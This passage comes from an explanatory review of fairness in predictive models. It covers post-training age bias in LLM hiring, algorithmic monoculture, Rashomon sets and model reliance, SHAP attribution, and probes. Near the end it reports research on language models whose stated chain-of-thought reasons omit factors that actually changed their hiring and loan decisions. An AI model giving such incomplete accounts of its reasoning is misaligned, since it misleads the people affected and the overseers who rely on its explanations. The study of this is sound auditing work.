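| Excluded, most affected demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Bone and colleagues attribute the overall rise mainly to agreement that was not about demographic traits. The differences in exclusion rates between groups, however, could only come from the name and graduation year, since the eight copies of an applicant had the same qualifications. With the post-trained models, the average exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older copies and 14.5% for the younger ones.

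The gap between the most and least affected groups grew from 5.4 percentage points to 9.5, and Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made inequality worse. But inequality fell when measured as a ratio. The most affected group was nearly three times as likely to be excluded as the least affected one with the base models, and less than twice as likely with the post-trained models. Both descriptions are correct, and the gap in percentage points measures how many more people are excluded in the most affected group.

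The clearest shared bias was against older applicants. Post-training lowered their callback rate by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. IBM's Granite 4 shifted the most, from no measurable age bias to a 10-point penalty for older applicants. The average shifts for race and sex favoured Black and female applicants, but one or two unusual models largely accounted for them.

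The common source in this case seems to be a training method, though the evidence for the exact step comes from one model, Olmo, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes at several stages of post-training. Olmo's penalty for older applicants was 5 points in the base version and 10 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The penalty hardly changed in the two later stages. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest increase in the model's response to qualifications. Bone and colleagues note that developers often fine-tune on the same public collections of examples, which could explain why different companies' models acquired similar biases, but they did not trace the age bias to any particular collection.

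Each contest had only two applicants, so one had to lose, and someone who lost to a strong rival might have beaten a weaker one. The 17.3% figure is therefore not the share of job seekers whom language models would shut out. Exclusion rates also depended heavily on the format of the question. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one applicant at a time on a scale from 1 to 10, the exclusion rates for each group were below 1% with the base models and between 47% and 55% with the post-trained ones. In both formats, post-training increased exclusion and older applicants fared worse, so those findings are more secure than any single percentage. The models were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

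### Algorithmic monoculture

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that behave alike. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who analysed it in 2021, compared it to planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Employers were biased before they used language models, but their biases varied. Bone and colleagues cite a large study of American employers in which the average employer was about 2% less likely to call back Black applicants, with wide differences between firms. An applicant turned away by a biased firm could therefore hope for better treatment elsewhere.

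Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to study what happens when firms' choices are correlated. They had 20 language models score 60 real résumés against 30 real job descriptions. In one simulation, up to 20 firms with the same vacancy each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used the same model with the same rankings, 75% would get none. When each of the 20 firms used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and Kim and colleagues point out that it would then be acceptable for every firm to reject them.

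Correlated choices can benefit some applicants. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person and each person could accept only one job, the applicants who found jobs did best when all firms used the same model. The favoured applicants received offers from many firms and took the one they liked most, and the other firms then moved down their lists. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all relied on a single model, because the applicants whom people had rated highest were then less likely to be hired. Firms did best with the newest model from each of five developers. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

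The simulation also shows that applying to more firms helps an applicant less when the firms share a model. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. When the firms all used the same language model, applying to 30 only doubled the chance.

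## Equally accurate models that use different variables

A lender whose model depends on postcode may be able to predict default about as well with a model that depends on debt. An applicant refused because of their postcode can reasonably ask why the lender didn't use the other model. The lender can't answer this by examining only the model it trained, so researchers study all the accurate models for a task together.

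### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named the existence of many good models after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the set of such models. In slightly simplified form, it is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε },

where F is the kind of model under study, L(f) is the expected error of model f, f* is the best model in F, and ε is the extra error that the analyst will tolerate. Fisher and colleagues allow f* to be any benchmark chosen in advance, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses.

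Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, explain why ε should usually be greater than zero. A model that does slightly worse on the available data may do better once deployed, so a tiny difference in measured error is a poor reason to exclude it. They suggest choosing ε large enough that the set probably includes the model that would perform best in deployment.

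In the lending example, a rule that uses only debt and postcode predicts default or repayment for each of four kinds of applicant, so there are 16 possible rules. Model A, which uses only debt, misclassifies 80 of the 1,000 applicants in the first region. If the lender tolerates four extra percentage points of error, four rules belong to the Rashomon set: model A, model B, a rule that predicts default for applicants with both high debt and a flagged postcode, and one that predicts default for applicants with either. If the lender tolerates only one extra point, model A is the only member.

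### Conflicting predictions and different workings

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, distinguish two ways in which equally accurate models can differ. In predictive multiplicity, the models make conflicting predictions about some of the available cases. In procedural multiplicity, they work differently internally, for example by using different variables. Predictive multiplicity is a special case of procedural multiplicity, because models that work in the same way give the same predictions, whereas models that work differently can still agree on every available case. Black and colleagues cite two credit models with identical predictions, one explained in terms of gender and the other in terms of income and tax payments.

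*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) uses "procedural multiplicity" differently, to mean the different choices that developers can make while building a model. These choices are a source of multiplicity, not a kind of difference between finished models. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) introduce a third term, "decision-basis multiplicity", for models that make the same prediction about a case using different features.

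Marx and colleagues measure predictive multiplicity in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other model in the Rashomon set. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to one other model in the set. Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy. In their artificial example with 100 cases, four models each get a different 25 cases wrong. Any two models disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%, but on every case one model disagrees with the other three, so ambiguity is 100%.

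The news organisation ProPublica collected records of American defendants to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. On these records, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions from the best one for more than 17% of people. The choice among such models could change the prediction for 44% of people.

With the four lending rules, ambiguity and discrepancy are both only 5%, although two of the rules, models A and B, share no inputs.

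### How much a good model has to rely on a variable

Fisher and colleagues measure a model's dependence on a variable by shuffling the variable's values between cases, so that each person gets someone else's value. The measure, called model reliance, is

MR(f) = (error of f after shuffling) / (ordinary error of f).

A value of 1 means that shuffling does not change the error, and a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles it. Model reliance is narrower than reliance as used so far, which covers any change in a model's output, because it counts only changes that affect accuracy.

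Model class reliance is the range of this measure over the Rashomon set:

[ smallest MR(f) for f in R(ε), largest MR(f) for f in R(ε) ].

If the lower end is 1, at least one good model does not rely on the variable. If the upper end is close to 1, no good model relies on it much.

| Rule predicts default for people with | Accuracy, first region | Reliance on debt | Reliance on postcode | Accuracy, second region |
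|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt (model A) | 92.0% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 92.0% |
| High debt and a flagged postcode | 90.5% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 82.4% |
| High debt or a flagged postcode | 89.8% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 77.6% |
| A flagged postcode (model B) | 88.3% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 68.0% |

With four extra points of error allowed, model class reliance runs from 1.0 to 4.0 for debt and from 1.0 to 2.7 for postcode. Both ranges start at 1, so the lender could drop either variable but not both. With two extra points allowed, only the first two rules qualify. The range for debt then starts at 1.9, so both rules rely on debt, but the lender could still drop postcode.

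The last column shows why reliance on postcode matters. Postcode is unrelated to debt in the second region, and shuffling postcodes in the first region imitates this and produces exactly the same error rates. A lender could have calculated the second region's error rates without any records from there, but only if it suspected that the link between postcode and debt might not hold.

Fisher and colleagues also propose a conditional version, which shuffles a variable only between cases that match on all the others. This avoids creating impossible combinations of values and isolates the information that only this variable provides. Model A's conditional reliance on debt is about 1.9. Model B's conditional reliance on postcode is exactly 1, even though postcode is its only input, because postcode doesn't help predict default among people with the same debt. The conditional version is therefore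 an unreliable way to check whether a model uses a proxy. It is better suited to testing whether the proxy adds information beyond the other variables.

### Race and sex in COMPAS scores

The company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret, so Fisher and colleagues used model class reliance to study what its scores depend on. They trained flexible models on the records of 3,373 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict each person's COMPAS score for violent reoffending. Because the models predicted this score rather than whether the person reoffended, the results don't show whether COMPAS is accurate. The Rashomon set contained models with an error up to about 10% higher than that of a reference model.

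| Variables shuffled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range over the Rashomon set | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of priors and whether the charge was a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some good models did not rely on race or sex, and shuffling the two raised the error of any good model by at most 56%. All good models relied considerably on age, criminal record and type of charge. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score, and possibly none.

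To apply this conclusion to COMPAS, they had to assume that at least one model in their set relied on each group of variables as much as COMPAS did. This is a weaker assumption than that they had reconstructed its formula, but nobody outside the company can check it.

The analysis can detect some proxies for race but not others. If COMPAS used a proxy that was missing from the records, such as an answer to a questionnaire, race would help to predict the score, and good models would tend to rely on it. But if the proxy was the number of priors, the models could use that number directly, and race would add little. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that arrests fall unevenly across races, so a criminal record can be both a reasonable predictor of risk and a proxy for race. Good models may therefore rely little on race even if the score depends heavily on a racial proxy that is in the records.

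### Equal scores that come apart under stress tests

When D'Amour and colleagues described underspecification in 2020, the usual explanation for a model's failure in new conditions was that using the wrong features had improved its accuracy on the training data. For example, a network that diagnosed skin lesions relied on the ink that dermatologists had drawn around moles they thought cancerous. The most accurate model for those photographs had to use the ink, so retraining the network on them would have produced the same fault.

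D'Amour and colleagues argued that many failures occur because the training data do not fully determine how a model behaves. They retrained models while changing only arbitrary details. The retrained models scored equally well on held-out data but differed from one another on stress tests, which examine behaviour that held-out data do not. A stress test can compare a model's accuracy across groups of people, measure its accuracy on data that differ in a chosen way, or alter single cases to see how the output changes. They found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. This variation matters more than any average loss of accuracy, because it shows that the same training data can produce models that behave differently.

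Researchers have since applied stress tests to many other tasks. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses prostate cancer as a case to study whether doctors' experience can help choose between models when the data don't settle the choice. Extra requirements may rule out some models but still leave several. According to *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), later work showed that adding requirements to model selection does not remove multiplicity in large neural networks, and that some multiplicity is inevitable with finite data.

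*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers from this literature. It divides developers' choices into three kinds: intentional choices, whose effects the developer understands; conventional choices, which follow common practice; and arbitrary choices, such as a random seed. Conventional choices can lead different companies to similar models. This helps explain why the models companies use can make the same mistakes, as the language models in the hiring studies did, even when a task allows many good models.

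### Training runs that differ only by chance

Apicella and colleagues studied arbitrary choices by training networks in groups of 100 and varying one source of randomness within each group. The source was the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, average accuracy was about 86% whichever source they varied, and the standard deviation within each group was at most half a percentage point. But ambiguity reached about 50%, meaning that at least two of the good networks gave different answers for about half of the test images.

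That figure understates the networks' consistency, because an image counts as ambiguous if even one of as many as 100 networks disagrees with the rest. If each of 100 networks had an independent 1% chance of giving an unusual answer to an image, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Ambiguity is the right measure for someone who wants to know whether any good model would have treated them differently, but it is much higher than the rate at which a typical pair of networks disagrees.

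To compare how the networks reached their answers, Apicella and colleagues used attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output. For pairs of networks that gave the same answer to the same case, they counted how many top-scoring features the two shared. On three datasets of numerical measurements, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest. Accuracy also varied most among these networks, by up to 1.8 percentage points on a spoken-letters dataset, so they were less closely matched in accuracy than the networks used on photographs. With photographs, the source of randomness made less difference to how many features the networks shared.

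The number of good models did not reliably indicate how much they differed. Changing the starting weights often produced fewer networks within the permitted margin, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions and top-scoring features. The evidence about features is indirect, since attribution methods can disagree even about a single network, and Apicella and colleagues caution against interpreting the scores as causes of the output.

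### Variables that nobody recorded

A Rashomon set contains only models that use the recorded variables, so a variable may seem indispensable only because the data omit a better one. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) try to account for both missing variables and the existence of many equally accurate models.

Suppose income affects default but the lender has no record of it. For each income level, some rule based on the recorded variables fits applicants at that level best. Each of these rules may do worse across all applicants than the best overall rule, but if the analyst can put a limit on their error, they all belong to a Rashomon set with that limit. The range of a variable's importance over this larger set covers its importance to each of these rules. If the analyst also allows for sampling error and for differences between income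 groups, the range covers the importance the variable would have if the lender knew everyone's income.

Donnelly and colleagues applied the method to 10,459 credit records from the company FICO. One of the variables is a risk score from an outside agency, which banks often pay for. Every nearly optimal model that used the recorded variables relied on this score. The best model was 71% accurate. When the limit allowed models that were only 68% accurate, the range for the score's importance included zero, so the researchers could no longer rule out a complete model that did without it. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other features "could easily replace" the score, which is too strong, because the result shows only that such features may exist, and nobody has yet found them.

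The method also depends on limits that the analyst has to supply. In tests with simulated outcomes, its ranges contained the true importance as often as intended, but Donnelly and colleagues had given it the true limits. A bank that does not know what it is missing would have to guess these limits.

### The case against a dispensable proxy

A lender usually defends using postcode by saying that it makes the model more accurate. That defence fails if another model is equally accurate and uses postcode less. Black and colleagues make this argument about features that many people find objectionable, including proxies such as postcode. They say that procedural multiplicity refutes the idea that only one set of features can reach a given accuracy.

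Model class reliance is a way to test the argument. If the range for postcode starts at 1, a good model of that kind doesn't need to rely on postcode. The lender has a better case for using postcode if the range starts well above 1, though a variable it hasn't recorded could still take postcode's place.

Official commentary on the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a lender justify a disparate impact only by a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. An equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, which lawyers call a less discriminatory algorithm, seems to be such a means. Black, Koepke and colleagues propose in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies using algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for one and use it.

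Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, report earlier work on mortgages in which a change to the training method reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13%, and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without loss of accuracy. They recommend that lenders with few resources start by comparing different kinds of model, which is less demanding than adjusting the settings of one kind at length.

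### Using a proxy less without discriminating less

A lender can stop using a proxy and still refuse loans to the same groups. In the lending example, ethnic group affects both postcode and debt. Suppose that a minority group makes up a fifth of applicants, that it is linked equally strongly to each variable, and that debt and postcode are otherwise unrelated. The match between debt and postcode in the first region then requires about 94% of the minority to have high debt, compared with 2% of everyone else, and the same percentages to live in flagged postcodes. Models A and B would each refuse 94% of the minority and 2% of the majority. Replacing B with A would improve accuracy and end the use of postcode, but the disparity would stay the same.

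In debates about criminal justice, experts recommend removing non-violent arrests from risk tools and seem to expect racial disparities to shrink as a result. Black, Raghavan and Barocas consider this expectation mistaken. They also warn that a developer could exploit procedural multiplicity by searching for a model that has innocuous inputs but makes the same troubling predictions. Anyone who wants to reduce disparities therefore has to measure them directly.

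Substitutes also make it difficult to tell whether a model has stopped using a proxy. The majority of the 25 weak clues described earlier identifies a person's group 94% of the time. Shuffling any one clue would multiply the 6% error rate by only about 1.13, which is that clue's model reliance. Shuffling all 25 together would raise the error rate to 50%, a reliance of about 8. An auditor who tested one variable at a time would find no important proxy. Fisher and colleagues' measure can handle groups of variables, but someone has to decide which variables to group.

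### What a search can miss

A successful search shows that a disparity was avoidable, but because no lender can examine every possible model, an unsuccessful search does not show that it was unavoidable. A duty to search therefore also needs a standard for how hard to look. *Allocation Multiplicity* adds that the models found may not represent all the equally useful ways of allocating loans, because results can differ between training and test data, lenders always pick the applicants with the lowest predicted risk, and all nearly optimal models may rate some qualified people as risky.

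The first problem gets worse as the search gets larger. Suppose that 100 models all refuse 28% of one group and 18% of another, and that an auditor measures each model on its own fresh sample of 200 people from the first group and 800 from the second. Every true gap is ten percentage points, but the smallest measured gap will average about one point. Testing all the models on the same people reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. A lender should therefore check the chosen model on data that played no part in the search.

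Choosing among equally accurate models cannot fix a flaw they all share. In the health-care case, developers who searched among accurate predictors of cost might have found a somewhat fairer one, but all of these models would have underestimated the needs of Black patients. Black, Raghavan and Barocas deliberately exclude the choice of target from their definition of multiplicity.

### The applicant whom another model would have approved

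A lender can't use accuracy to explain why it refused someone whom an equally accurate model would have approved. If it chooses the least discriminatory model, it has a reason for that choice, but this may be little comfort to an applicant refused under that model who would have been approved under another.

The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Black, Raghavan and Barocas discuss, argues that nobody is entitled to have a particular model chosen over an equally accurate one, so someone who loses a job offer when an employer switches to a less discriminatory model has not been unfairly deprived of it. This is a good answer to the charge that the switch is itself discriminatory, but it is less satisfying when the employer never considered the alternatives. Kathleen Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become a problem only in an algorithmic monoculture. Other legal scholars want protection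 against arbitrary decisions even when a single firm makes them.

In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) try to make the models agree by editing their predictions. Their main method takes the two models that disagree most, uses held-out records to identify which is less accurate where they differ, and moves that model's predictions towards both the recorded outcomes and the average prediction of all the models. Repeating this often brings disagreement close to zero while keeping accuracy competitive.

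Haghighat and colleagues point out that this method cannot correct a bias the models share, because it causes no disagreement between them. To correct shared bias, the researchers use two further methods, one of which changes recorded outcomes to which the good models give a very low probability. That can remove recording mistakes, but it can also remove real events. With a cut-off of 10% predicted probability, it would change the records of about 39 people in the lending example who really did default, although they had low debt and lived outside the flagged postcodes.

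Edited predictions may give applicants more consistent treatment. But agreement produced by editing is no longer independent evidence that a prediction is correct, because the models would agree even if their original predictions had differed.

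## What transparency shows about the variables a model uses

Many models can predict loan default about equally well, so a lender that wants to know whether its own model uses a proxy has to examine that model. If the model is simple enough, people can read it. Otherwise, they can calculate how much each input contributed to a prediction, take measurements inside the model or, if it is a language model, read the explanations it generates.

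### Models simple enough to read

An interpretable model is one whose predictions people can work out from its structure, such as a short list of if-then rules or a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A reader can see whether a linear model gives postcode a weight and how large that weight is. Researchers discovered by inspecting pneumonia models that they predicted lower risk for patients with asthma.

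Reading a model helps less when several inputs carry the same information. The majority vote among the 25 weak clues described earlier is a linear model with 25 equal weights. Anyone can read those weights, but they don't show that the vote identifies a person's group 94% of the time. Hancox-Li (2020) similarly argues in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that an experienced data scientist may realise that a model can reconstruct race from a combination of other inputs, but most people who receive the same race-neutral explanation will not.

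A weight can also look worse than it is. In the earlier case, where a flagged postcode raises debt, the model that removes postcode's effect on the risk score does this by giving postcode a negative weight. A reader who objected to any weight on postcode would reject this model in favour of one that used debt alone and left the effect in place.

A transparent model may still have opaque inputs. A readable model of the FICO credit records shows how much weight it gives the outside agency's risk score, but not whether the agency used postcode to calculate that score.

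A company can also choose which readable model people see. Hancox-Li describes a study of equally accurate models of reoffending, where race mattered less in the models in which criminal history mattered more. A company could pick a model in which race looks unimportant, and its explanation of that model would still be accurate. Hancox-Li calls this a moral hazard and suggests showing people how much a variable matters across all the good models, for instance by reporting model class reliance.

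The risk is greater when a company keeps an opaque model and explains it with a simpler one that imitates it. In an experiment that Hancox-Li discusses, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani wrote several simplified explanations of one model for bail decisions, all of which matched its predictions about equally well. Participants found the explanations that left out race and gender much more acceptable than those that included them.

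### Attribution scores

An attribution method divides a single prediction among the model's inputs. SHAP, the method that Thackshanaramana used to compare models, relies on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The inputs join one at a time, in every possible order, and each one receives the average change in the expected output when it joins. For n inputs, the share of input i is

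φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all the orders, S is the set of inputs that joined before i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The rule does not say what to expect while some inputs are missing, so whoever applies it has to decide.

Model A uses only debt. Its output is 1 when it predicts default and 0 when it predicts repayment. For an applicant with high debt and a flagged postcode, the output is 1. The average output in the first region is 0.2, so the amounts attributed to debt and postcode add up to 0.8.

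The observational version of SHAP averages the model's output over people who match the applicant on the known inputs. Of the 200 people in flagged postcodes, 175 have high debt, so the expected output given the postcode alone is 0.875. The interventional version sets the known inputs to the applicant's values and draws the others from the whole population, which breaks any link between the known inputs and the others. The share of people with high debt therefore stays at 20% when the postcode is set to "flagged".

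| Inputs known | Observational v(S) | Interventional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Postcode | 0.875 | 0.2 |
| Debt | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the observational version, postcode adds 0.675 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.3375. Debt adds 0.8 if it joins first and 0.125 if it joins second, so its share is 0.4625. In the interventional version, postcode adds nothing in either order, so its share is 0 and debt's is 0.8.

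### Whether an unused input should get credit

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the interventional version is right. Their simplest example is a function that returns the first of its two inputs, in data where the two are always equal. The observational version gives both inputs equal credit, although the function ignores the second.

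Janzing and colleagues' argument depends on separating an applicant's real features from the values entered into the program. Debt and postcode may affect each other or share a cause in the world, but the program's output depends only on the values entered, and anyone with access to the program can change those one at a time. Calculating interventional shares therefore requires no causal graph of the world. The original justification for SHAP used observational averages, but the software approximated them with interventional averages because these were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the justification mistaken, and they warn other researchers against trying to improve the software by making it match the theory.

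The main objection to breaking the links between inputs is that it creates unrealistic cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model has never learned from such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary, and the attribution will partly reflect behaviour that no applicant would encounter. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both the interventional version, which creates these unrealistic cases, and the observational version, which requires a further model of how the inputs are related.

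The objection matters little for model A, whose output is known for every combination of debt and postcode, but it matters more for a large neural network. Still, unrealistic cases are sometimes the only ones that can distinguish two models. If debt and postcode always matched, the observational version would give each of them 0.4 for this applicant, whether the lender used model A or model B. The interventional version would give the whole 0.8 to the input the model used.

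An auditor who works only from recorded inputs and outputs has the same difficulty. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, treat each input in turn as if it were a medical treatment and estimate its effect on the model's output with standard methods for observational data. Those methods assume positivity, so they cannot separate the effect of debt from that of postcode in records where the two always vary together.

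*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each version suits a different purpose. Someone who wants to know how a particular model behaves needs attributions that are true to the model, which the interventional version provides. Someone studying a disease may not care which of several correlated genes a model used, and needs attributions that are true to the data.

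They tested the first claim on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, and set the features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, as the paper partly acknowledges. In a linear model, the interventional value of an input is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when the input is set to the average. The test also measured only the predicted risk, not whether the changes would help anyone repay.

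For the second claim, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional one when the model was a type of regression that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking is therefore useful for choosing which genes to test. But a method that is true to the data can still credit variables that are not causes. The observational version assigns 0.3375 to postcode in a region where moving people to other postcodes would prevent no defaults.

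The observational version can also assign credit to a variable that the model never received. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size from the health records of 25,535 people. When they included body mass index in the calculation, it received a share of the credit because it correlates with the other variables. They suggest that auditors could use this to detect a model that implicitly depends on an excluded sensitive attribute.

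The lending example shows a weakness in that suggestion. Suppose again that a fifth of applicants belong to a minority group, and that 94% of that group have high debt. For a minority applicant with high debt, an observational calculation with debt and ethnic group gives ethnic group a share of about 0.37. The same calculation for model B, with postcode in place of debt, also gives about 0.37. These scores show that each model's predictions are associated with ethnic group, but not whether the association arises through a cause of default or a proxy for one.

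*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which uses the causal relationships among features to separate direct from indirect effects. If living in a flagged postcode raised people's debt, this version would assign postcode an indirect effect on model A's output. But the analyst must know the causal relationships. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of 105 works that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They propose that researchers report their assumptions when they publish attributions, including what it means for a feature to be absent.

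### When explanations should match across models

Two attributions can differ because the models differ, because the methods differ, or because the software estimated them from too few samples. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) examined all three causes in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained up to 100 networks on each of four datasets, varying only the starting weights. The networks' outputs were almost indistinguishable, but when two networks gave the same label to the same case, their attributions usually differed a great deal. Different methods also disagreed about the same network. Even one method applied twice to one network could give different results, and the default number of samples in a popular software package was too low for many of the networks.

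Hancox-Li argues that whether such differences matter depends on what the explanation is meant to explain. If the aim is to explain how a model works, explanations of models that work differently should differ. Correct explanations of models A and B should therefore name different variables, even though the models predict the same thing for most applicants. But someone who wants to learn why people default is asking about the world. If equally good models lead to different answers, any single answer may reflect an arbitrary choice of model.

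According to Hancox-Li, stable explanations are also desirable when developers want to improve a model or when a company explains a refusal to a customer. People tend to hear such an explanation as a justification, and they expect it to rest on something real about borrowers. An applicant who later learned that a hundred other explanations would have served equally well could reasonably feel misled.

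The argument rests on the same idea as Levins's robust theorems. Hancox-Li leaves open how far equally accurate models count as independent. If they were all trained on the same records, a stable explanation is good evidence of a pattern in those records but weaker evidence of a cause. For example, if application forms often recorded debt wrongly, most accurate models would rely partly on postcode, and postcode would consistently appear in their explanations.

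### Shortcuts that nobody was looking for

Demonstrations of attribution methods often start with a shortcut that the researchers already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't already suspect one. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They confirmed that a network had learned the shortcut by adding it to new images and checking that the network's prediction switched to that class for more than 85% of them.

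The researchers tested attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered. They also tested a method that measures dependence on a user-defined concept and one that lists the training images with the most influence on a prediction. When the researchers knew what to look for, the attribution maps and the concept method could reveal the tag and the stripes, but they were less effective for the blur. When the shortcut was unknown, none of the methods could reliably reveal it. One reason is that a person who doesn't know about the tag may examine only images without it, so the maps can't highlight it. The maps also wrongly suggested that the network relied on a mark it did not use.

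Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. No kind of explanation helped unwarned participants recognise the faulty models. Only the concept method helped those who had been warned, and only for visible shortcuts.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. Using a measure from information theory, it finds that explanations contain significant information about whether a network relies on an unknown shortcut. The two findings can both be true, because a statistical comparison of many explanations can pick up differences that a person looking at a few would miss. An auditor still needs a way to extract that information and identify the shortcut.

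Explanations of tabular data are easier to inspect than explanations of images, where an auditor may have to notice a faint mark, because the columns have names. But an auditor who sees that postcode has a large share of the attribution still has to suspect that it might be a proxy.

### Measurements inside a network

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. If a probe can predict applicants' race from the activations of a lending network, those activations contain information about race, even if race was not an input. This may not be direct evidence that the network has learned a copy of race.

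A network can contain information it does not use. Suppose the first layer of a network copies both debt and postcode, and the later layers use only debt. A probe on the first layer could recover the postcode perfectly, but erasing the postcode from that layer would not change any prediction.

A probe can also succeed because the property is associated with something else that the network does use. If 2% of the majority have high debt, then with the figures above, a probe could identify ethnic group for about 97% of applicants from the debt value inside model A. Erasing everything that helps to predict ethnic group would then erase debt as well, so the change in predictions would not show whether the model uses ethnic group. An intervention inside a network therefore has to remove all the information in question and nothing else, which is difficult when that information overlaps with other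 information.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe detects with what drives a model's answers. They studied Gemma 2, a language model from Google, as it judged factual statements after being told to answer incorrectly. An existing probe could use the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The researchers analyzed these activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses them as a combination of 16,384 features, few of which are active at once.

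The researchers ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how many answers changed between "True" and "False".

| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6% |
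| The 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5% |
| 16 features that ranked highly on both lists | 12% |
| 16 features chosen for alignment and strength of activation | 18% |
| 16 random features | 1% |

The features most aligned with the probe had a larger effect on the probe's reading than those ranked highly on both lists, but a smaller effect on the model's answers. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which parts of a network matter. Removing the probe's entire direction still changed 18% of answers, so the result does not show that the probe had found something irrelevant. The removals did not make the model more truthful. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell.

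The study covers one model, one layer and one task unrelated to protected attributes, so its percentages are weak evidence about lending models. But its method also applies to them. An auditor who can decode race from a network should change that information and see whether the predictions change. Causal abstraction extends such interventions to test whether a whole network follows a given causal structure.

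### The reasons a language model states

Language models often produce a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the answer. If the text cites an applicant's postcode as a reason for refusal, an auditor can start by investigating how the model used postcode. If it doesn't, the auditor still needs to know whether the model might have used it.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for factors that affect models' decisions but don't appear in their stated reasons. They tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. For each task, another language model read 30 sample cases and suggested factors that might influence the decision. They then produced two versions of each case, one emphasising the suggested factor and one removing or reducing it, and compared the decisions over hundreds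 or thousands of cases. A factor counted as unstated if the models cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

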